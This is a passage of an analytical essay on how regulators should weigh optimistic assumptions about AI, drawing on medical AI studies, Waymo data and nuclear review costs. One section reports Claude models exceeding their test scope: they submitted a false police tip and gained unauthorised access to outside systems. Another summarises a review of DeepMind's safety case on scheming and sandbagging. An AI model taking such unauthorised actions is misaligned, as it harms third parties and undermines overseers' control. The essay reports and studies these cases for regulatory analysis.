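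In both cases, people had relevant evidence before anyone died. Kroll and colleagues think this is typical of disasters. They argue that the hazards behind Chernobyl, Bhopal and the loss of *Challenger* were well known beforehand, but that social, political and economic pressures kept organisations from acting. If so, a regulator may often find a false assumption by asking engineers and operators what worries them. Hindsight probably exaggerates the pattern, because investigators look for ignored warnings after a crash, but hardly anyone collects warnings about systems that went on to work.

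### How often people catch AI mistakes

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of supervision, each more demanding than the last. In the first, a person takes over when the system reaches its limits, as Uber expected its operator to do. In the second, a person has to spot errors in the system's output, as the radiologist does in the tumour example. In the third, a person and a system have to perform better together than either would alone. The paper warns that supervision can easily fail, and that a poor arrangement gives people responsibility for preventing harm without the power to do it.

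*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023) measured how well 27 radiologists spotted errors in suggested classifications of mammograms. The suggestions supposedly came from an AI system, and the researchers deliberately made some of them wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
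| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists gave the right answer less than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. The company in the tumour example assumed that radiologists would catch nine mistakes out of ten. The comparison isn't exact, because the radiologists in the study were choosing between several categories, and the experiment doesn't show how they would have done without a suggestion. It was also small, and nobody's health depended on the answer. On the other hand, the suggestions were wrong far more often than a good product's would be, which should have made the radiologists more suspicious.

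Training may not prevent automation bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a study of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a course on using AI and were given a language model's advice on six cases. Doctors who received advice with errors in three of the cases scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for those who received error-free advice.

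These experiments test whether people can correct a machine, but a regulator may be more interested in whether people do better with it than without it. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments and found that, on average, people with AI did better than people alone. The more ambitious claim that people and AI together do better than either alone did not hold, because on average the combination did worse than whichever of the two was better alone.

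In medicine, the strongest evidence for the modest claim is a Swedish trial of breast screening with about 106,000 women. Gommers and colleagues (2026) published its full results in *The Lancet* in January. AI software scored each mammogram for risk and marked suspicious areas. Most mammograms then went to one radiologist, and those with the highest scores went to two. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI.

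In one trial, screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and caused no more false alarms. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common with AI, but that difference could have been due to chance. Earlier results from the trial showed that AI cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

A regulator that had assumed AI would make this screening programme worse would have been wrong. The trial measured how many cancers radiologists and the software found together, so it didn't need a separate assumption about how often radiologists correct the software. But it used one AI system and fairly experienced radiologists in one country, so a hospital with a different product or less experienced staff can't assume it will get the same result.

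### Accuracy in new hospitals

Many approvals assume that a program will work as well in use as it did in tests. In *Beyond Benchmarks* (2025), Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues share Bloomfield and Rushby's concern that no theory connects an AI system's test results to its performance in use. If a car protects its passengers in a crash at 50 km/h, the laws of motion imply that it will also protect them at lower speeds. No such law covers deep learning, the technique behind most recent AI.

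One example is a talking toy that has to refuse dangerous requests. If every dangerous request in the test contains the word "help", the toy could pass by refusing any request with that word. It would then answer a dangerous request that didn't contain it.

This argument explains why test results can mislead, but not how often they do. A hospital can also evaluate a program without a theory, by trying it on a random sample of its own patients. The result should hold as long as the patients, equipment and program stay much the same.

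Stanovsky and colleagues want human approval for high-risk uses of AI until the theory improves. That would replace the optimistic assumption that tests predict behaviour with the optimistic assumption that people will catch mistakes. The mammogram experiment suggests the second assumption may be no safer.

An older review, *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis* (Yu, Mohajer and Eng, 2022), gives some idea of how often accuracy falls. It covers 86 programs that researchers had tested both on data like their training data and on data from elsewhere. A perfect score is 1.

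| Fall in score on outside data | Programs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Any fall | 70 | 81% |
| At least 0.05 | 42 | 49% |
| At least 0.10 | 21 | 24% |

The estimate of p therefore depends on how precise the assumption is. If a company claims that its program will do at least as well everywhere, the claim will usually be false, though chance alone would produce a lower score about half the time. If it claims that the score will fall by less than 0.10, the claim will be false about one time in four.

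A fall in performance can matter a lot when many hospitals use the same product. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) examined a program, used by hundreds of American hospitals, that warned of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The developer had reported scores between 0.76 and 0.83, where guessing gets 0.5, but the program scored 0.63 at one university hospital. It missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis there, while raising alerts for 18% of all patients.

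Both studies predate the general-purpose models that companies now build into medical products, so they are a better guide to narrow programs like the one in the tumour example.

### Recalls of AI medical devices

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee et al., 2025) examined 950 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024. Companies had recalled 60 of them (6.3%), often more than once. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, and the most common cause was diagnostic or measurement errors.

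The 6.3% figure is a poor estimate of how often optimistic assumptions fail. It includes some recalls for faults unrelated to the AI, and companies can often fix a fault with a software update. But it leaves out devices whose errors nobody has noticed. If a program and a radiologist both miss a tumour, the hospital may never connect the patient's later diagnosis with the scan. Many of the devices had been on sale for only a short time, so more of them will probably be recalled.

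### Driverless cars

Waymo's cars are the best example of an optimistic assumption about AI holding on public roads. In July 2026 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded US research body, published a comparison with human drivers in the same areas and years. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) found that Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile that were serious enough to report to the police, and that they ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often.

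TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles over about 50 million driverless miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. That 68% reduction is much larger than the 10% improvement that RAND used as the lenient standard in its model of waiting to deploy driverless cars.

The hardest part of the comparison was deciding which crashes to count. Companies must report many minor incidents that a human driver would never report to the police. Teoh and colleagues judged from the descriptions whether a reasonable person would have reported each one. They counted 22% of the incidents involving highly automated vehicles as reportable or possibly reportable. If the same share applies to Waymo's driverless cars, the researchers would have had to count about 70% to make the difference disappear, so the conclusion doesn't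 depend on a few borderline cases. Police never hear about some human crashes, which probably makes human drivers look safer than they are.

The results also varied by city. ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) reports that Waymo's crash rate per mile was 76% lower than local human drivers' in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco. A regulator that expected the Phoenix result in San Francisco would have been too optimistic, though still right that the cars were safer than human drivers.

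Waymo's own figures are even better. In September it claimed that its cars had 841 fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have had over 271 million miles, an 82% reduction, according to Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026). This implies about 185 crashes instead of 1,026.

None of this is strong evidence about deaths. Even if a fleet drove 271 million miles without a death, a regulator could be 95% confident only that its death rate was below about 1.1 per 100 million miles, which is close to the human rate.

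Waymo's results don't apply to other companies either. A regulator that trusted every developer of driverless cars in 2018 would have trusted Uber as well as Waymo. Waymo's driverless service also doesn't depend on an attentive person in the driver's seat, which was the assumption that failed in Tempe.

### Claude's actions outside its tests

Developers test AI models partly to find dangerous behaviour, and they assume that the test itself won't harm anyone. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, October 2026) reports cases in which this assumption failed. During tests and internal work, Anthropic's Claude models ran commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website and obtained restricted data. Some of the websites involved belonged to US federal, state or local agencies.

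Anthropic said the cases it had found had "minimal real-world impact". Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, reports that the company nevertheless cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

The people affected may judge the harm differently. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that a Claude model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The tip was marked as spam, so it probably did little damage. But it took two months for anyone to detect and report the mistake, and the police called that delay unacceptable.

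Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four earlier, more serious incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet connection, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. One outside partner had built all four tests, so the incidents were not four independent failures of the assumption.

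Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts, and the fourth in a set that the search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. Four in 481 million is less than one in 100 million, but that rate doesn't measure the risk of running a cybersecurity test, because most of those transcripts had nothing to do with such tests.

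The rate was far higher in a test by the UK AI Security Institute. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs (21%) and affected real people and organisations. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, and the model ran without the cybersecurity safeguards used on Anthropic's general-release models. With so few runs, the true rate under those conditions could be from about 11% to 35%.

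The two rates differ by a factor of about 25 million because they measure different things. A developer could quote the lower rate to reassure a regulator, and a critic could quote the higher one to alarm it. The regulator needs a rate measured under conditions like those in which people will use the model.

Severity has to be estimated separately from frequency, because an assumption that fails often may do little damage each time (p is high and L is low). But one harmless failure doesn't prove that the next will be harmless. A Lion Air crew landed safely despite a fault that killed 189 people on the same aircraft's next flight.

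### Ranges for different kinds of assumption

No single value of p fits all optimistic assumptions about AI. The evidence supports rough ranges for five kinds.

| Assumption | Chance that it is false | Harm when it has failed |
|---|---|---|
| People will catch nearly all of a system's mistakes, though nobody has tested this in realistic use | More than 50% | From a wrong diagnosis to 346 deaths |
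| A medical program's score will fall by less than 0.10 in a new hospital | About 25% | Missed illnesses and false alarms |
| An authorised AI medical device will not need a recall | At least 6% | From minor faults to wrong diagnoses |
| A model with internet access will never act outside the limits of a test | Close to 100% over many runs | Mostly minimal, according to the developer |
| A system performs at least as well as people did without it, and a large trial or tens of millions of miles support this | Less than 5% for the outcomes measured | No failure in the two examples here |

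The 25% and 6% figures come from counts, while the others are judgements. The estimate for human supervision is the least certain because it relies on small experiments and on accidents that investigators studied because people died. Researchers may also choose to test products they already suspect. The true figure for supervision could be lower in workplaces that train, monitor and rotate their supervisors well.

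Even so, most of these figures are above the 9% at which refusing at once became the best choice in the tumour example. The 2% used there for the company's claim about radiologists was much too low if nobody had tested the claim. A regulator could ask the company for a weaker claim, such as that radiologists miss fewer tumours with the program than without it. The Swedish trial found this kind of claim to be true for breast cancer, and the company could test it for its own program without knowing how many of the program's mistakes each radiologist catches.

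## What scrutiny costs and how many errors it finds

Untested assumptions about AI seem to fail often enough that many are worth checking, if a check doesn't cost too much and usually finds the fault. Whether a check is worthwhile depends on three quantities in the earlier formula: the cost of scrutiny (c), the detection rate (d) and the chance of a false refusal (f).

### From one question to a full review

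The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) sends applicants written questions when an application leaves something out. The NRC's *Processing Requests for Additional Information* (2021) requires each question to cite the relevant rule, explain what is missing and ask for specific information. The NRC can deny the application if the applicant doesn't reply within 30 days or another agreed period. Staff may ask only for what they need to establish reasonable assurance of safety, not to achieve "zero risk".

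The cost of one question is hard to estimate. GAO's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2017), a report by Congress's audit office, found that NRC offices didn't specifically track how many questions they sent. But NRC's *New Reactors Business Line Fee Estimates* (2025) gives the staff hours for whole reviews. The last column below is the average hours multiplied by the 2024 rate of $317 an hour, excluding contractor costs.

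| Review | Fewest hours | Average | Most hours | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change to a licence | 30 | 263 | 1,819 | $83,000 |
| Early permit for a site | 14,626 | 29,104 | 64,940 | $9 million |
| Certification of a reactor design | 108,000 | 179,395 | 257,104 | $57 million |

Reviewing an average licence change costs the NRC about $83,000, including all the questions it asks, so one question usually costs much less. Certifying a design takes nearly 700 times as many hours as that review.

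NuScale said in 2020 that it had spent more than $500 million and two million hours of labour preparing its small reactor's application for a full review, though it would have had to do much of the engineering anyway. The Nuclear Energy Institute's *Recommendations for Enhancing the Safety Focus of New Reactor Regulatory Reviews* (2018) reports that NuScale had incurred $29 million in review costs after 14 months and expected a final bill of $55–65 million, compared with the NRC's original forecast of $40 million.

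The NRC accepted NuScale's application in March 2017 and certified the reactor design in January 2023, according to World Nuclear News' *Uprated NuScale SMR design gets US approval*. The staff's safety review took about three and a half of those years. The review of a second, more powerful design based partly on the first took 22 months and finished under budget (NRC, 2025). Scrutiny can therefore take less time and money when a regulator already knows the product.

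The questions caused only part of the delay. The NRC's *Lessons Learned from the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Staff's Review* (2022) explains that NuScale applied before it had finished designing the pipework or testing an important valve in the emergency cooling system. The company also asked for 60 days to answer each question instead of 30, and met that deadline about 70% of the time. A company that hasn't tested an assumption will see a question about it as the cause of a delay, even when the delay comes from the company's own unfinished work.

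The review also made NuScale's design safer. The company changed the design during the review, partly to complete it and partly to address the NRC staff's concerns. One problem was that emergency cooling might redistribute boron, which absorbs neutrons, and so let the chain reaction restart. The NRC doesn't separate the faults its staff exposed from those NuScale found itself, so this case shows that expensive scrutiny can find serious errors but not how often it does.

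Medical devices cost far less to review. Most AI devices reach the American market through 510(k) clearance, in which a company shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. In the 2025 financial year the FDA charged $24,335 for this and aimed to decide within 90 days. Those 90 days exclude the time the FDA spends waiting for the company, which has up to 180 days to answer a request for more information. A question that takes an hour to write could therefore keep a product off the market for six months. In the tumour example, the longest delay that the trial could justify was about seven months.

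### The limits of expert time

When experts are scarce, their hourly rate understates the cost of questioning an assumption, because they have less time left to question others. For example, a team with 400 hours left this year could spend them all on one study that prevents an expected loss of 4 units, or on four 100-hour checks that prevent 2 units each. The study might be worth much more than the team's wages, but to run it the regulator would give up the 8 units of loss that the checks would prevent.

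The Nuclear Energy Institute argues that unnecessary questions from the NRC are bad for safety because they draw staff and engineers away from more important problems. The institute represents companies that pay the NRC's fees, but the NRC partly agrees. Its staff divided the NuScale review among specialist branches, and reviewers didn't always know how much their part mattered to the overall risk. Some parts got more attention than they deserved.

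The shortage may be worse for AI. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside audits of the leading developers, lists quickly increasing the number of auditors without lowering their quality as one of the most urgent tasks. A law that requires more audits than qualified people can carry out might reduce d instead of raising it.

### Does safety testing slow a company down?

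In 2025 the bloggers Scott Alexander and Rohit Krishnan disagreed about how much safety rules cost AI developers. Alexander's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* starts from the budgets of METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that test models for dangerous abilities. He estimates these at $5 million and $15 million a year, and allows $25 million for a large company to do similar work. He expects GPT-6 to cost $25–75 billion to train, so testing would add at most 0.1%. People at AI companies told him that complexity, staffing and delay would add more to the cost than the tests themselves, and suggested a total of 1%. He thinks later rules, such as outside audits, might add another 1%.

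Krishnan replies in *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* that nobody can separate testing from the rest of a company's work. Facebook's legal department has about 2,000 of the company's 80,000 employees, or 2.5%, but Krishnan thinks it slows the business by far more than that. He calls this "coordination friction" and expects it to affect whom a company can hire and how fast it can try new ideas.

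Alexander answered that his 1% already includes this friction, so raising it again would count the same cost twice. Krishnan was willing to accept 1–2% as the extra expense, but thought friction limits how fast the whole organisation can move rather than adding a percentage to its costs.

Neither Alexander nor Krishnan measured the delay. Alexander's 1% is an informal estimate by insiders, and Krishnan gives no figure for how much Facebook's lawyers slow the company down. It would be useful to know how many days pass between finishing a model and releasing it. For a company that releases a model every six months, 1% is less than two days. If the company had to hold each model back for two weeks while testers finished, the delay would be about 8%.

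The percentage also depends on the size of the developer. Tests that cost $25 million add 0.1% to the cost of a $25 billion model but 10% to the cost of a $250 million one.

Alexander agrees that some rules are a heavy burden. He contrasts tests that a few rich companies run on their models with Colorado's 2024 AI law, which requires schools, hospitals and businesses that use AI for decisions to do yearly assessments. By that reasoning, a regulator should test the tumour program once, at its maker's expense, instead of asking every hospital to do it. But many radiology programs become less accurate in new hospitals, and a single test can't find a fault that appears only in some hospitals, so the cheaper arrangement would find fewer faults.

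### Six reviewers and a DeepMind safety case

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't cause severe harm by "scheming", or secretly pursuing aims its developers didn't intend. DeepMind reasoned that a model could do this only if it was as stealthy as the most skilled humans and had at least a basic awareness of its own situation. In tests, Gemini didn't appear to meet these conditions.

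*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes how six outsiders with experience in safety engineering, AI governance and machine learning reviewed this argument. Together they spent roughly 620 hours, each working about one day a week for three months. At the NRC's hourly rate, that would cost about $200,000. The NRC spends less than half as many hours on an average licence change, but more than 280 times as many on certifying a reactor.

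The reviewers first read the safety case separately so they wouldn't influence one another. They then checked the logic of each step, listed ways the model could cause harm, and looked for examples that contradicted DeepMind's claims. Finally, they wrote three counter-arguments.

- **The tests can't show that the abilities are absent.** They covered a narrow range of tasks, and DeepMind hadn't proved that the model wasn't deliberately underperforming.
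- **Human oversight may not work.** DeepMind compared the model with an employee under supervision, but a model can act faster than an employee and produce more than anyone can check. Many copies can also make the same mistake at once.
- **Testing the product isn't enough.** Other safety-critical industries also examine how an organisation develops and manages a product.

One of DeepMind's premises was that people under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm. The reviewers offered two counterexamples. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers, and in 2012 a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes. Neither failure required stealth, but only CrowdStrike's meets the reviewers' definition of severe harm, which is losses above $1 billion, at least 100 deaths or thousands of casualties.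 It caused estimated losses of at least $2 billion in Britain alone. Because it was an accident, it shows that ordinary checks can miss a disastrous change, but not that someone trying to cause one would be likely to succeed.

Barrett and colleagues concluded that the tests moderately supported the claim that Gemini lacked these abilities on DeepMind's tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked them in use. They also couldn't tell which Google employees would use the model, or whether DeepMind had relied on the safety case when deciding to deploy the model.

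The main text of their paper doesn't report any changes DeepMind made in response to the review. DeepMind clarified its main claim before the project began and could comment on a draft near the end, but there was little discussion in between. The review appeared in April 2026, ten months after the date on Gemini 2.5 Pro's model card. A regulator that wants such a review to affect its decision has to commission it earlier. The findings could still improve DeepMind's next safety case.

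### How many flaws do reviewers find?

The DeepMind review found many flaws, but nobody knows how many it missed, so its detection rate is unknown. Researchers can measure a detection rate by planting errors. In *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability to detect them?* (2008), Schroter and colleagues inserted nine major errors into each of three medical papers and sent the papers to 607 reviewers for the *British Medical Journal*. Reviewers found an average of 2.6 errors in the first paper, 2.7 in the second and 3.0 in the third, and training made little difference.

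That is a detection rate of about 30%, well below the break-even rate of just under 50% for the tumour trial. A regulator's staff may do better, because they have more time than an unpaid reviewer and can question the applicant. But a safety case can be longer and harder to follow than a medical paper.

Adding reviewers helps if they notice different things. If each reviewer independently has a 30% chance of finding a given flaw, at least one of two will find it 51% of the time, and at least one of six will find it 88% of the time. Adding reviewers doesn't help with the kinds of flaws they all overlook.

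A regulator can estimate how many flaws its reviewers have missed without planting any. Suppose one reviewer finds 12 flaws, another finds 10, and six of these are the same. The first reviewer found six of the second's ten, which suggests that the first reviewer's 12 are about 60% of all the flaws, or about 20 in total. Together they have found 16, so about four remain. Biologists use the same method to estimate animal populations. It underestimates the total if some flaws are hard for everyone to see, and it works only if the reviewers begin by working separately, as the DeepMind team did.

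Extra reviewers also raise more mistaken objections, which matters if any objection leads to refusal. In the tumour program example at 2% doubt, if each reviewer has a 30% chance of exposing a false assumption and a 10% chance of condemning a true one, one reviewer is worth 0.60 − 0.49 = 0.11 units before costs. With two reviewers, the chance of exposing a false assumption rises to 51%, but the chance of condemning a true one rises to 19%, and the value falls to 0.09. Reviewers are more useful if they raise questions for the company to answer than if each can veto the program. If the company's answers clear up nine in ten mistaken objections without hiding any real fault, the value of two reviewers rises to about 0.93.

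The regulator might also appoint someone to argue against approval. In *Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002), Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey studied 201 employees and managers who made decisions in groups of three. Groups tend to look for information that supports the choice they already prefer, and real disagreement reduced this bias more than assigning a devil's advocate did. The experiment measured how people looked for information, not whether they found faults in a safety argument. Ord and colleagues suggested having one team try to show that a risk is real, and that team may work better if some of its members believe it is.

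### What a clean test result proves

Testing a system has a limit that better reviewers can't remove. If a system fails in a proportion q of cases, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − q)^n. The largest failure rate that a clean result leaves plausible, with 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − q)^n = 0.05

For small q, this gives q ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. The limits given earlier for Utah's prescribing pilot, 3% after 100 clean cases and 0.6% after 500, come from this rule.

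Even one failure raises the upper limit considerably, to about 4.7/n, and two raise it to about 6.3/n. To show that a system fails in fewer than one case in 1,000, a company needs about 3,000 cases with no failures, 4,700 with one, or 6,300 with two.

The rule also assumes that testers recognise every failure. If they notice only half, 100 cases with no observed failures are consistent with a failure rate of up to 6%. The rule further assumes that the cases are independent. Suppose a company tests its program on 100 scans at each of five hospitals and sees no failures. If failures depend mainly on a hospital's scanner, the 500 scans amount to a test of only five scanners. The result would be consistent with the program failing on up to 45% of scanners.

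A regulator that refuses a system after a single failure will also reject many good ones. In the table below, a good system fails one case in 1,000 and a bad system fails one in 100.

| Cases tested | Failures allowed | Chance of catching the bad system (d) | Chance of refusing the good system (f) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 63% | 10% |
| 300 | 0 | 95% | 26% |
| 500 | 1 | 96% | 9% |
| 1,000 | 4 | 97% | 0.4% |

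Going from 100 to 300 cases without allowing any failures raises d but more than doubles f. With 1,000 cases, the regulator can tolerate a few failures and make both errors rare. Spending more on a test can therefore protect good products as well as patients. Larger tests work for common errors that each do limited damage, such as a missed tumour, but nobody could run 1,000 trials of a system whose failure might destroy a reactor.

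### Reviews that give false reassurance

A poor review can be worse than none. In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, a lawyer who led an independent review, reported in 2009 that the aircraft's safety case should have exposed the design flaws behind the accident. BAE Systems, which drew up much of the case, had left 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified while giving the impression that the work was complete.

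Haddon-Cave found that people had assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. This optimistic assumption led them to treat the safety case as paperwork to confirm that the aircraft was safe, when they should have used it to test the assumption.

A clean review can also make people drop other precautions. In the tumour example, the trial misses 40% of false assumptions and gains 0.21 units overall. Suppose hospitals trust the program more after a successful trial and stop offering patients a second scan. A missed fault would then do more harm, and if L rose from 100 to about 126 in those cases, the trial's gain would disappear.

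In *Understanding*, Bloomfield (2026) shares Guerra and Khlaaf's worry that engineers who automate safety documents will understand their systems less. People often think they understand a complicated system until someone asks them to explain it step by step. Bloomfield proposes that everyone with a role in a decision write down what they understand about the system, so that others can challenge it. He presents this as work in progress. A company could have an AI model write these statements too.

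*The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) explains how AI drafts might narrow what safety engineers look for. It describes four effects on an engineer who starts from an AI system's list of hazards. Siddique and Bloomfield both took part in the DeepMind review.

- The list suggests what counts as a hazard, so other kinds are harder to think of.
- Checking the list takes time that the engineer could have spent looking for hazards that it leaves out. Siddique estimates that engineers spend 60–70% of their effort on checking.
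- Engineers doubt themselves when they find something that isn't on the list, and may drop it.
- Managers see how quickly the AI system works and allow less time for the analysis.

Siddique argues that these effects multiply. If each left an engineer with 80% of their ability to find new hazards, all four together would leave 0.8^4, or about 41%. The AI system's own findings could still make up for the loss. An engineer who would find 70% of the hazards alone would now find about 29%. If the engineer's and the AI system's findings are independent, the AI system would have to find at least 58% of the hazards by itself for the pair to do as well as the engineer alone.

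This is a theory, and the 60–70% is Siddique's own estimate. Regulators can reduce most of these effects with little effort by having engineers write their own list of hazards before they see the AI system's. The engineers can then ask the system what is missing. This order keeps much of the benefit of using AI, as long as managers still allow enough time for the first list.

### Can safety measures make failure worse?

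Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, make a more radical objection. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet above the ground, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk would help her climb higher but wouldn't prevent the fall, so with it she would probably die instead of breaking a few bones.

Their argument about AI has the same form. A serious failure will happen at some point. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the more harm we should expect. Safety measures postpone the first failure, so AI will be more powerful by then. Since we shouldn't do what we expect to make things worse, we shouldn't adopt the measures.

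Cappelen and colleagues consider three kinds of reply.

- **Optimism.** Safety may improve faster than the danger grows, so a serious failure isn't certain. They answer that safety always depends on fallible people and equipment, and that near-perfect control is much harder to achieve than damage. Even if safety and danger stayed evenly matched on average, a brief lapse could be disastrous.
- **Mitigation.** We can limit the damage, as a net would for the climber. They accept that this sometimes helps, but think that the same human weaknesses affect it and that nobody can undo deaths. Mitigation may also delay failure until AI is more powerful.
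- **Holism.** The first failure isn't all that matters. People might learn from it, or AI's benefits before then might outweigh the harm. They reply that lessons may come too slowly and that nobody can predict the benefits with confidence. They admit that they have no decisive answer to someone who thinks a serious first failure would persuade people to stop for good.

The argument depends mainly on the assumption that failure is certain. Suppose a weak AI system would certainly fail and do 10 units of damage, while a safety measure would let developers build a stronger one that could do 100. If the stronger system is also certain to fail, the measure increases the damage tenfold. If the measure has a 95% chance of preventing failure, the expected damage falls from 10 units to 5. The measure reduces expected damage whenever that chance is above 90%, so someone can reject the conclusion without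 believing that safety measures are perfect.

The objection hardly affects narrow systems. Cappelen and colleagues exempt ordinary precautions from it, such as sterilising surgical instruments, because these don't make the instruments more dangerous over time. Similarly, checking whether radiologists catch the tumour program's mistakes doesn't make the program more powerful.

For the most advanced models, the effect of scrutiny depends on what follows it. The argument gives no reason to avoid a review that leads a regulator to refuse approval. A clean review may add to the risk, because it can attract money and users to a developer that goes on to build something stronger. A regulator could limit this by approving only the version it examined and requiring a new review when the developer makes the model more capable or gives it access to more tools.
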